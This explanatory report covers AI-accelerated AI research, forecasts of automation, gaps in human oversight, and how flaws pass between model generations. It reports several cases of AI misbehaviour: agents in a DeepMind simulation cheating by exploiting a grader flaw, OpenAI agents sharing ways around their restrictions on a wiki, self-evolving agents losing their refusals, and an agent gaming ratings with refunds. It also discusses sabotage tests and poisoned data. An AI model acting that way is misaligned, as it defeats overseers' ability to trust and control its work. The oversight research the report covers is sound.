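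The calculation treats progress as the combined growth of software (algorithmic efficiency) and training computing power. The two multiply each other, so their growth rates add. AI speeds up only software, so the whole increase has to come from software. In the table, one unit equals the old growth rate of training computing power.

| | Software and computing power had contributed equally | Software had contributed twice as much |
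|---|---|---|
| Old rate of progress | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Doubled rate of progress | 4 | 6 |
| Part from computing power, unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Part from software | 3 | 5 |
| Necessary software speed-up | 3 times | 2.5 times |
| Necessary labour uplift | 9 times | 6.25 times |

The last row assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling research effort takes nine times the labour. Cotra uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

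Diminishing returns raise the labour uplift needed. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old pace. Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast, and the next advance takes 25 percent more effort than it would have at the old pace. The company then needs about 3.1 times the research effort, and squaring that gives a labour uplift of nearly ten. Cotra also estimates about ten but says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

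The correction keeps growing while the acceleration lasts. If λ and β are both 1 and efficiency used to triple every year, three months at 2.5 times the old pace would require a labour uplift of about 14, and six months would require about 33. If the true uplift is only ten after many months, either the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than those values imply, or software progress has sped up less than METR estimates.

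The result depends most on the assumption that labour and computing power are equally important, because this sets the exponent in the calculation. Tripling software progress would take a labour uplift of about 5 if labour accounted for two-thirds of research effort, but 27 if it accounted for one-third. Assuming a software speed-up of 2.5 rather than 3 makes much less difference.

If labour replaces computing power as poorly as in the bottom row of the earlier table, no labour uplift could triple research effort. METR's result is therefore some evidence against a very tight computing bottleneck, provided AI is the main cause. It doesn't rule out a looser bottleneck that starts to matter later. Anthropic might also have moved chips from other work to experiments, or found ways to make each experiment use less computing power.

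An uplift of ten means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking. This is worth more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji, and earlier surveys showed that people easily overestimate such gains.

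Other estimates point to a smaller uplift, though they are older. Kwa (2026) argued in July that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implied an uplift of more than 2, if each line was as useful as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making everything staff did four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate is well above that, so it should shift the views of people who had expected little acceleration more than the views of those who already believed the companies.

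### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its AI timelines five days after METR's assessment came out. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his position that week, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. He had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

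The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait, as he said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026. Anthropic's Jack Clark made his forecast in May, and METR's *Notes* include a simple model that Kwa published in February. The table compares their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's model | AI automates 99 percent of AI research and development | About 2032 |
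| Clark | An AI system can build its own successor without people | At least 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a large deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
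| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median estimate of 2040 |

These forecasts disagree less than the dates suggest, because they are about different events. Clark's 60 percent and Erdil's 20 percent cover almost the same period, and one person could believe both by thinking that AI will probably be able to build its successor by the end of 2028, but that there is only a one-in-three chance of this leading to an explosion by then. In 1965, Good treated the second event as following from the first. In the growth model, it follows only if the elasticities are large enough.

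Even after AI research is fully automated, the next generation of systems might not arrive much sooner. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, points out that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next, and that rising validation costs could limit growth. A successor that takes months to train and test will still take months if computing power is the limit.

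The AI Futures Project and Erdil disagree about the next few years. Some of the shortest forecasts come from extending recent trends. Cotra says a "naive extrapolation" of compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads and reaches nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That measure can jump when many tasks cross its threshold together, so it is an unreliable way to predict a date.

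Progress may also be faster on tasks that a computer can check. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long those tasks take people. The original version of this measure showed the length doubling every four months, and a November update found continued exponential progress in some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

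Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improve at the old pace. In that case, the AI Futures Project could be roughly right about AI research but wrong about virtually all tasks. Patel's evidence from mathematics fits this possibility, since computers can check many proofs. However, a narrow system might discover a much better way for models to learn, and the acceleration would then spread to broad capabilities.

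The differing assumptions described in CSET's report *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) help explain why these forecasts still differ after METR's result. Someone who thinks research is limited mainly by labour will see the doubling as an early stage of a larger increase, because AI can supply ever more labour. Someone who thinks it is limited mainly by computing power can explain the same doubling as agents working through a backlog of experiments that need little computing power but that people never had time to set up. Both explanations fit the past year, but if the second is right, the gains will shrink as the backlog runs out.

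### The measurement that could decide it

The most useful measurement would be ε(*R*,*C*), which is how much research effort each improvement in AI adds when computing power stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues consider estimating the whole condition, and tracking when it might pass 1, arguably the most important empirical task in this area. They have almost no evidence on ε(*R*,*C*), and suggest a randomised trial to measure how extra capability affects productivity.

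A company could test whether AI-led research speeds itself up by giving similar research teams the same problems and computing budget. Half the teams, chosen at random, would use its newest model, and the rest would use one that scores five points lower on the Epoch index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the teams with the newer model would have to improve algorithmic efficiency about twice as fast as the others for the feedback loop to sustain itself. The company would also need to test the improvements in large training runs, because methods that work on small models may not work on large ones.

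Because the elasticity can change, the company would have to repeat the trial with each generation of models and give some teams less computing power. If the newer model's advantage stayed above the break-even point even for those teams, forecasts like the AI Futures Project's would look much stronger. If the advantage shrank as the AI labour grew, Erdil's longer timeline would be more plausible.

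Comparing teams that use two different models would avoid two problems METR had in its own trials. Reluctance to work without AI weakened those trials, and METR couldn't reliably measure the time of people running several agents at once. In this comparison, every team has AI, and the company can measure the teams' results instead of their hours.

Existing staff estimates can't replace such a trial. Anthropic's researchers put their uplift at about 4 in March, and the October polls gave a figure of about 12. If both figures were accurate and applied to all research effort, the increase would exceed the break-even rate only if the newer model scored less than about eight points higher. But the March figure is a survey median and the October figure is an average of emoji votes, so the tripling may partly reflect the change of method.

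Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would still be opinions but would bear directly on whether labour can replace computing power. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but without the starting share, economists can't tell how much of its research effort now comes from AI.

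## Can people check work they no longer do?

Faster research gives people more to check, but AI systems can help with the checking, so people who delegate research don't automatically lose track of it. They will if the amount to check grows faster than their ability to check it, or if they get worse at checking because they no longer do the research themselves.

### How an oversight gap opens

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) distinguishes how much oversight AI research needs from how much people could provide and how much they do provide. The need grows with volume and speed, because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people can. It also grows if agents make more mistakes than people, or if someone has tampered with their training data. Higher stakes increase it too, because a bad decision to train a new model can do more harm if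 each model is a bigger step up from the last.

Checking work takes knowledge as well as time. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to review the work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that helped them spot errors. The results can also become harder to understand, for example if agents use unfamiliar mathematics.

Companies may also check less than they could, because checking costs money and delays releases. Hiring more reviewers would help a company that lacks capacity, but not one whose managers let staff skip reviews.

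Some effects of automation narrow the gap. Agents can take over routine work and leave researchers more time for checking, although researchers may spend it making models more capable. Agents also leave more detailed records than people do, and a company can monitor them constantly, which human staff wouldn't accept. They may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. Chan and colleagues therefore treat whether automation widens or narrows the gap as something to measure.

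There are signs that this gap is widening at the leading companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. This is one person's account, but it suggests that researchers are becoming both less able and less willing to check the work.

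### How supervisors lose their skills

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching an automatic process may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

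Watching an automated system is no easier. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they have no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

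A reviewer can usually spend an afternoon on a proposed change to AI research code, whereas the operator of a chemical plant may have only seconds to act. The limits on attention therefore apply mainly to people who watch agents as they work, but the loss of knowledge affects everyone who supervises them. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running the plants themselves, and that later generations would lack those skills. Today's senior AI researchers learned by writing code and running experiments, while junior staff make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hires.

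*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that asks permission for every step trains its user to click "approve", because nearly all the requests are harmless. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

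Mitchell and colleagues describe how these habits could then affect the next model. If developers use people's approvals as a training signal, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the model learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make careful review less likely, which makes the next round of approvals a worse signal. It is plausible that this could happen without anyone intending it, but they present it as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed system.

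The evidence for skill loss is uneven. Some of it comes from people writing essays with a chatbot, which is a poor guide to how experts review code. The randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, are more relevant. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average saved no significant time. This shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but not how quickly someone who already has the skill will lose it.

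Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. The second, which seems stronger, is that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. An engineer can learn which mistakes a particular model tends to make, but that knowledge may be out of date a few months later.

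Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotating staff between tasks, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Whoever approves a piece of work shouldn't benefit from its approval. Companies could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a control system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors in only a sample of finished work, and telling reviewers about them afterwards, should damage trust less.

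Regular practice without AI reduces a researcher's output by less than the share of working time it takes up, however much AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a researcher works four times as fast with AI and spends one day in ten without it. Over ten days, the researcher does the equivalent of 37 days of unaided work instead of 40, a loss of 7.5 percent. If AI made the researcher ten times as fast, the loss would be 9 percent.

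### When output rises eightfold

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024. A hypothetical example shows how such a rise can affect review. Suppose a company used to make 1,000 code changes a month, and people read them all. It now makes 8,000. If reviewers read twice as fast, they can read 2,000, or a quarter of the total. If 2 percent of the changes contain a defect, there are 160 defects a month.

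If people choose what to read at random, they will read about 40 of the defective changes and miss 120. They can do better by reading the riskiest changes first. Suppose one-fifth of the changes affect sensitive parts of the system, such as the training code, and that these include half of the defective changes. If people read all 1,600 of these and used their remaining time to read 400 of the other 6,400, they would miss about 75 defective changes.

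An automated reviewer can read everything. The last column of the table assumes that it catches a third of all defects, spread evenly across the changes.

| How people choose what to read | Unread defects without automated review | Unread defects with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 120 | 80 |
| Riskiest changes first | 75 | 50 |

Using both methods cuts the number of unread defects by more than half, but the company had none before output rose. The automated reviewer would have to catch nearly three-quarters of the 75 defects to bring the number down to 20, the total the company used to produce in a month.

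The result also depends on which defects the automated reviewer finds. If the roughly 53 it catches in this example were all in changes that people were going to read anyway, 75 defects would remain in the unread changes, compared with only 22 if it caught them all there. A company therefore needs to know how much the problems found by its automated reviewer and its staff overlap, which an overall catch rate doesn't measure.

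Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it enters the codebase. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. All of those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, and Anthropic says that some of the best engineers in the field wrote the code. This is good evidence that Claude can catch mistakes that skilled people miss.

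The test leaves open what would have happened to the other two-thirds. It also covers only bugs that caused an incident somebody noticed. A small error in the analysis of an experiment may cause no such incident, but it could lead researchers to adopt the wrong training method. As Claude writes more of the code, a Claude reviewer may overlook the same mistakes as the Claude that wrote it. The test also involved ordinary bugs, not code that an AI had deliberately written to escape notice.

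False alarms also matter, because people have to check them. If the automated reviewer in the example flagged 800 of the 8,000 changes and was right about 53, the flagged changes would make up two-fifths of all the changes people had time to read.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of reduced attention in open-source AI projects, whose reviews are public. They studied 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from the typical regular contributor rose by 183 percent. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes.

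Reviewers seem to be spreading about the same effort over more code. Contributors with evidence of AI use submitted about three times as much code as before, and each line received just over a third as many comments, so by a rough calculation the total number of comments per contributor barely changed. Some of the fall in comments per line may be harmless, since cleaner code needs fewer comments.

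Formal review has declined less than commenting. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no detected AI use, about the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter had the lowest rate, below 30 percent. A company that reports only how many changes people reviewed could therefore miss a large drop in how closely they read them.

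### Measuring the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research. Several cover AI's abilities or how companies divide spending and computing power. The table lists the metrics most directly related to oversight.

| What the company records | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in AI-produced work, how closely people reviewed it and when they found the defects | Whether the gap is growing | Some defects stay hidden, and companies may define "defect" and "review" differently |
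| How often its checks catch an AI system told to sabotage research | How well the checks could work | The test doesn't show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| How much time researchers spend on checking | How much oversight people provide | Time spent is not the same as attention |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a large training run | How much oversight is needed | Staff may understate AI's role |
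| Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | How much oversight is needed | AI systems may evade detection |

Companies could also list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the easiest places to start. They think the defect records would take the most work, partly because a company has to track which parts of its output came from AI and follow them for months.

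The defect records are probably worth the effort because they can help the company tell whether the agents' work or the review of it has got worse. Suppose the company eventually finds defects in 4 percent of the unreviewed changes made in spring and 1 percent of the reviewed ones. For changes made in autumn, the figures are 4 and 2 percent. The agents' work is no worse, but review used to remove three-quarters of the defects and now removes half. This comparison is fair only if the company chooses at random which changes to review, since otherwise the reviewed changes may be the riskier ones.

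Mitchell and colleagues would add measures of the reviewers. If they spend less and less time on each request but approve just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, they may no longer be reviewing in any useful sense. These measures are also a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use them to judge performance, and staff who know the company times their reviews can leave a window open while they do something else.

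### Complaints that nobody read

A company can also miss good warnings. In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) summarises *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper about a simulated mathematics conference. A hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, and an automatic grader checked their proofs. The agents could post on a noticeboard, message one another and study every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating.

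In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the grader, others copied the method, and within 27 minutes the group had got the remaining 34 marked as solved.

Twenty-four of the agents refused to cheat and objected. Some warned their peers, and others filed reports that explained the flaw and suggested fixes. One said it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored the integrity of the contest. The agents believed their reports were going to the organisers, but nobody was monitoring that channel. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the researchers read the complaints only after the run. The agents could not challenge a false proof or remove it from the library.

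The organisers therefore had an accurate account of the problem and no process for acting on it. Occasional checks might not have been enough, because someone who looked at the complaints once an hour would have had a 45 percent chance of looking during those 27 minutes. Bainbridge argued that failures too fast for an operator to respond to need a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For a group of research agents, the response could be to pause the run after several agents file similar complaints. This might sometimes stop good work, but a person could look into the complaints and restart the run.

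Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish auditing agents' work afterwards from monitoring it in real time and steering it. The DeepMind researchers could audit the contest because the agents had left full records. Monitoring and steering would have required a person or an automatic process to act during the contest.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. The paper concludes that cutting off communication between the agents would have been a mistake, because the channels that spread the cheating also let other agents discover and report it. But at least one of the objectors guessed that it was in an alignment test, and agents may behave differently in ordinary work, so companies shouldn't count on a quarter of their agents to object.

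Agents have also exceeded their instructions outside simulations. In June 2026, OpenAI agents permitted only to read the web left about 18,000 messages on a German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Clark reports that outside researchers discovered the messages and made the case public. The researchers found that the activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, probably because the company stepped in. OpenAI later acknowledged the "wiki incident" and said it was working out when and how to share such cases. It has also acknowledged the later break-in at Hugging Face.

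Both incidents involved agents working together, which makes checking harder. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. A reviewer who reads one agent's log may find nothing wrong with a message whose meaning is clear only when it is read with a hundred others.

The number of disclosed incidents is also a weak guide to how often agents exceed their instructions. A company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents even if its agents behave no worse, and outsiders usually see only those it reports or that happen in public.

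### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues object that a company can't tell from such metrics when to stop. Nobody has agreed, for example, whether a 30 percent fall in the time spent on review is too much. In October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits, which would work like the oral defence of a thesis. If the people responsible for a piece of research couldn't explain it, the company would have to pause that work.

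Auditors, preferably from outside the company, would choose a "contribution", such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment, which might involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be responsible for all of it, however much AI did. The auditors would first study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice so that the team has little time to cram. Team members could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

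The team must deeply understand how the system is designed, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. They must also be familiar with the findings and how they analysed them. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. No single person has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

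A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the team stops developing that contribution, and the company may not release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. An appeal doesn't lift the pause. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a bad result, because people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

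This would make the Beijing scientists' rule that AI systems should not improve themselves without human approval somewhat more meaningful. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless without understanding.

Auditors can't examine everything, so they would take a sample. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99 percent chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5 percent would. Random audits are good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss one badly understood change. Auditors would also pick some contributions because they looked risky.

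The meetings themselves would hardly slow a company down. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of training the auditors and giving them access. With four people at each meeting, each audit would take six hours of staff time.

Staying ready for an audit would take far more time. If a team completes 50 contributions in a quarter and needs six extra hours to understand each one properly, that adds 300 hours, even if the auditors examine only one contribution or none. A failed audit could set a company back further, because pausing a widely used part of the training system might hold up a whole model. The burden would be heaviest where companies had delegated most. The scheme is meant to work this way, but it also gives companies a reason to weaken it when a rival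 is close behind.

Some researchers want to automate the whole process, with AI reviewing AI. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown such review to be adequate, so human understanding should remain a requirement until someone does. This requirement is reasonable while the evidence for automated review consists of findings like Anthropic's one-third figure. It will become harder to defend if automated reviewers catch nearly everything and the audits still slow the work.

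Understanding research doesn't make it right. The audits deliberately don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures, so a team could pass by explaining a bad idea clearly. The work itself would need to be tested too. Outside auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access, which is one argument for making such audits a legal requirement.

No company has tried a comprehension audit yet, and a pilot could be hard to interpret. If nearly every team passed, staff might understand their work, or the questions might be too easy. To test this, auditors could give a few people a day or two to study projects they had never worked on, then examine them too. If they also passed, the audit would be measuring how well people can prepare for an exam.

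## Do flaws spread as AI systems train and instruct one another?

A flaw that reviewers miss in one model can end up in whatever that model helps to build. Some people expect such flaws to accumulate. Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, calculates that an alignment method that works 99.9 percent of the time would work only about 95 percent of the time after 50 generations of models, and about 60 percent after 500. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a 1 percent drop in safety per generation, too small for most monitoring to detect, compounds to a 40 percent drop after 50 generations.

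Others expect better models to find and remove flaws instead, including ones they inherited. In the August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents trained bad behaviour out of other models, which gives this view some support.

### What a 2 percent loss adds up to

Suppose a model has a trait its developers want, such as admitting its mistakes, and each generation has a 98 percent chance of passing it on. If the generations are independent, the trait survives *n* generations with probability 0.98^*n*. That probability is about two in three for 20 generations and about one in two for 34.

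Independence is a doubtful assumption, because each generation helps make the next. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which each round depends on earlier results and amplifies them. This dependence could make the trait more or less likely to survive. If a training method preserved the trait last time, a company that reuses it will probably preserve the trait again. But the risk of losing the trait may also rise, because more capable models are harder to check. A system that redesigns the improvement process might also relax the tests for accepting changes, so *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that any guarantee about the old process needs checking again.

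The table shows how much these assumptions matter. In every row, the chance of loss in the first generation is 2 percent.

| Assumption | Chance that generation 20 has the trait |
|---|---|
| Each generation is independent | 67% |
| The risk of loss grows by a tenth each generation | 30% |
| Developers restore a lost trait one time in ten | 85% |
| Developers restore a lost trait one time in two | 96% |
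| 2 percent of training methods always lose the trait, and the rest never do | 98% |

Even weak correction makes a large difference in the long run. If developers have a one-in-ten chance of restoring a lost trait in each generation, the chance that a model has the trait levels off at about 83 percent instead of falling towards zero. Although the last row looks the safest, a company that used one of the bad methods for all its models would lose the trait in all of them together.

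A flaw can also grow or shrink as it passes from one model to the next. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1 percent of the time. If that rate grows by a fifth each generation, it reaches 38 percent after twenty generations. If it shrinks by a fifth each time, it falls to about 0.01 percent. Experiments can help settle the disagreement by measuring which of these happens.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

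Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself have harmful side effects. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and found safety problems with all four.

In one test, a coding agent worked on real software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before the test, but only 54.4 percent when it could see the saved strategies, although the underlying model hadn't changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to only 66.9 percent.

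Models that trained themselves with the Absolute Zero method, using problems they wrote themselves, also became gradually less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A customer-service agent changed much more abruptly. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed. An estimate that assumes a steady percentage loss per generation would predict failures like this one poorly, because the early rounds gave no warning.

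*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of refusals to the content of saved experience, which mostly tells an agent how to get things done and so makes it more inclined to act when it should refuse. All seven models tested became less safe after saving experience only from harmless tasks. On one set of harmful web-browsing requests, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 37 to 51 percent. When the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 percent, so the longer prompt didn't explain the rise. Adding examples of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

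It's less clear how long the decline continues. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99 percent to about 70–75 percent over 500 steps, with most of the drop in the first 200. But in Zhao and colleagues' longest runs, safety was still getting worse after 800 steps.

Researchers in this area often look for failures, which makes it hard to tell how common failures are. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update their own instructions, memory or tools with matching agents that couldn't. The self-updating agents nearly always completed more tasks, but they had safety failures that the matching agents avoided. The researchers had searched for tasks on which self-updating would cause harm and the matching agent would stay safe, so the difference in safety would probably be smaller in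 ordinary use.

An unsafe skill that an agent has learned also does no damage until it is reused. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on tasks that included some malicious ones. All 21 wrote unsafe skills for later use, but only 15 went on to cause harm in a new session. A developer who finds such a skill can delete the file, but the behavior is much harder to remove once the agent's records have been used to train its successor.

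### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of their experiments. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. After discarding any output that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, they used 10,000 of the sequences to train a "student", which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction about the animal. For most of the animals tested, the student named the teacher's favourite as its own more often than a student trained on ordinary number sequences did.

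When the researchers used politicians instead of animals, one student model gave "Donald Trump" in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the ordinary student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a company screening the data would have had little basis for detecting the difference. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect.

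Other researchers have found that the effect depends on certain conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to a training method that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two different model families in either direction. If both are right, a company that trains a new model faces less risk from the effect than one that quickly updates an existing model using that model's own output.

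The effect extends beyond favourite animals and text that the teacher wrote. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire abilities this way, such as counting letters more accurately. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student received only the scores the teacher gave as a judge. The trait came through in only 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, but AI companies often use one model to score another's training. A student may also pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a test for the original trait could miss the change.

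Deliberately poisoned data is another risk. In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### What happens over many generations

Most experiments on subliminal learning stop after one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran theirs for ten generations. They trained a model to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. That copy wrote the numbers for the next one, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the first model always mentioned owls. The next generation mentioned them 56 percent of the time, and the tenth 21 percent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

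The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction of the owl-loving models. From the first to the fifth generation, this signal kept an average of 95.5 percent of its strength per generation. From the fifth to the tenth, it kept 98.5 percent. The second figure is close to the 98 percent in the simple model, but the rise matters more over many generations. If the signal kept losing 1.5 percent per generation, about 15 percent of its original strength would remain at generation 100. The curve that Vo and colleagues fitted to their data predicts 45 percent.

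When the researchers removed the system prompt that the models had trained with, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but the internal signal was still there. A safety test could therefore miss an inherited flaw if its conditions differ slightly from those in training. Finding the flaw by looking inside the model would also be hard. The researchers needed the original owl-loving models to build their measurement of the signal, and a company looking for an unknown flaw would have no such reference.

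The trait may also have persisted unusually well in these chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because most of their output passed the filter for number sequences. In a fourth chain, hardly any output passed, and the trait disappeared.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven traits, including flattery and contempt for humanity, would grow as models were repeatedly trained on their predecessors' output. The traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In one set of 270 runs, a trait grew substantially only 12 times. In another part of the study, growth usually disappeared when the researchers repeated the run with different random choices. The affected models also tended to become incoherent. For example, one that had learned superstitious optimism eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

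Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, was the exception. In Roe and colleagues' version, each model continued from the previous one and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Traits grew under many settings, often without making the model much less coherent. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. This makes sense because this kind of preference training keeps pushing the model away from where it started, whereas copying tends to lose a little of the trait each time.

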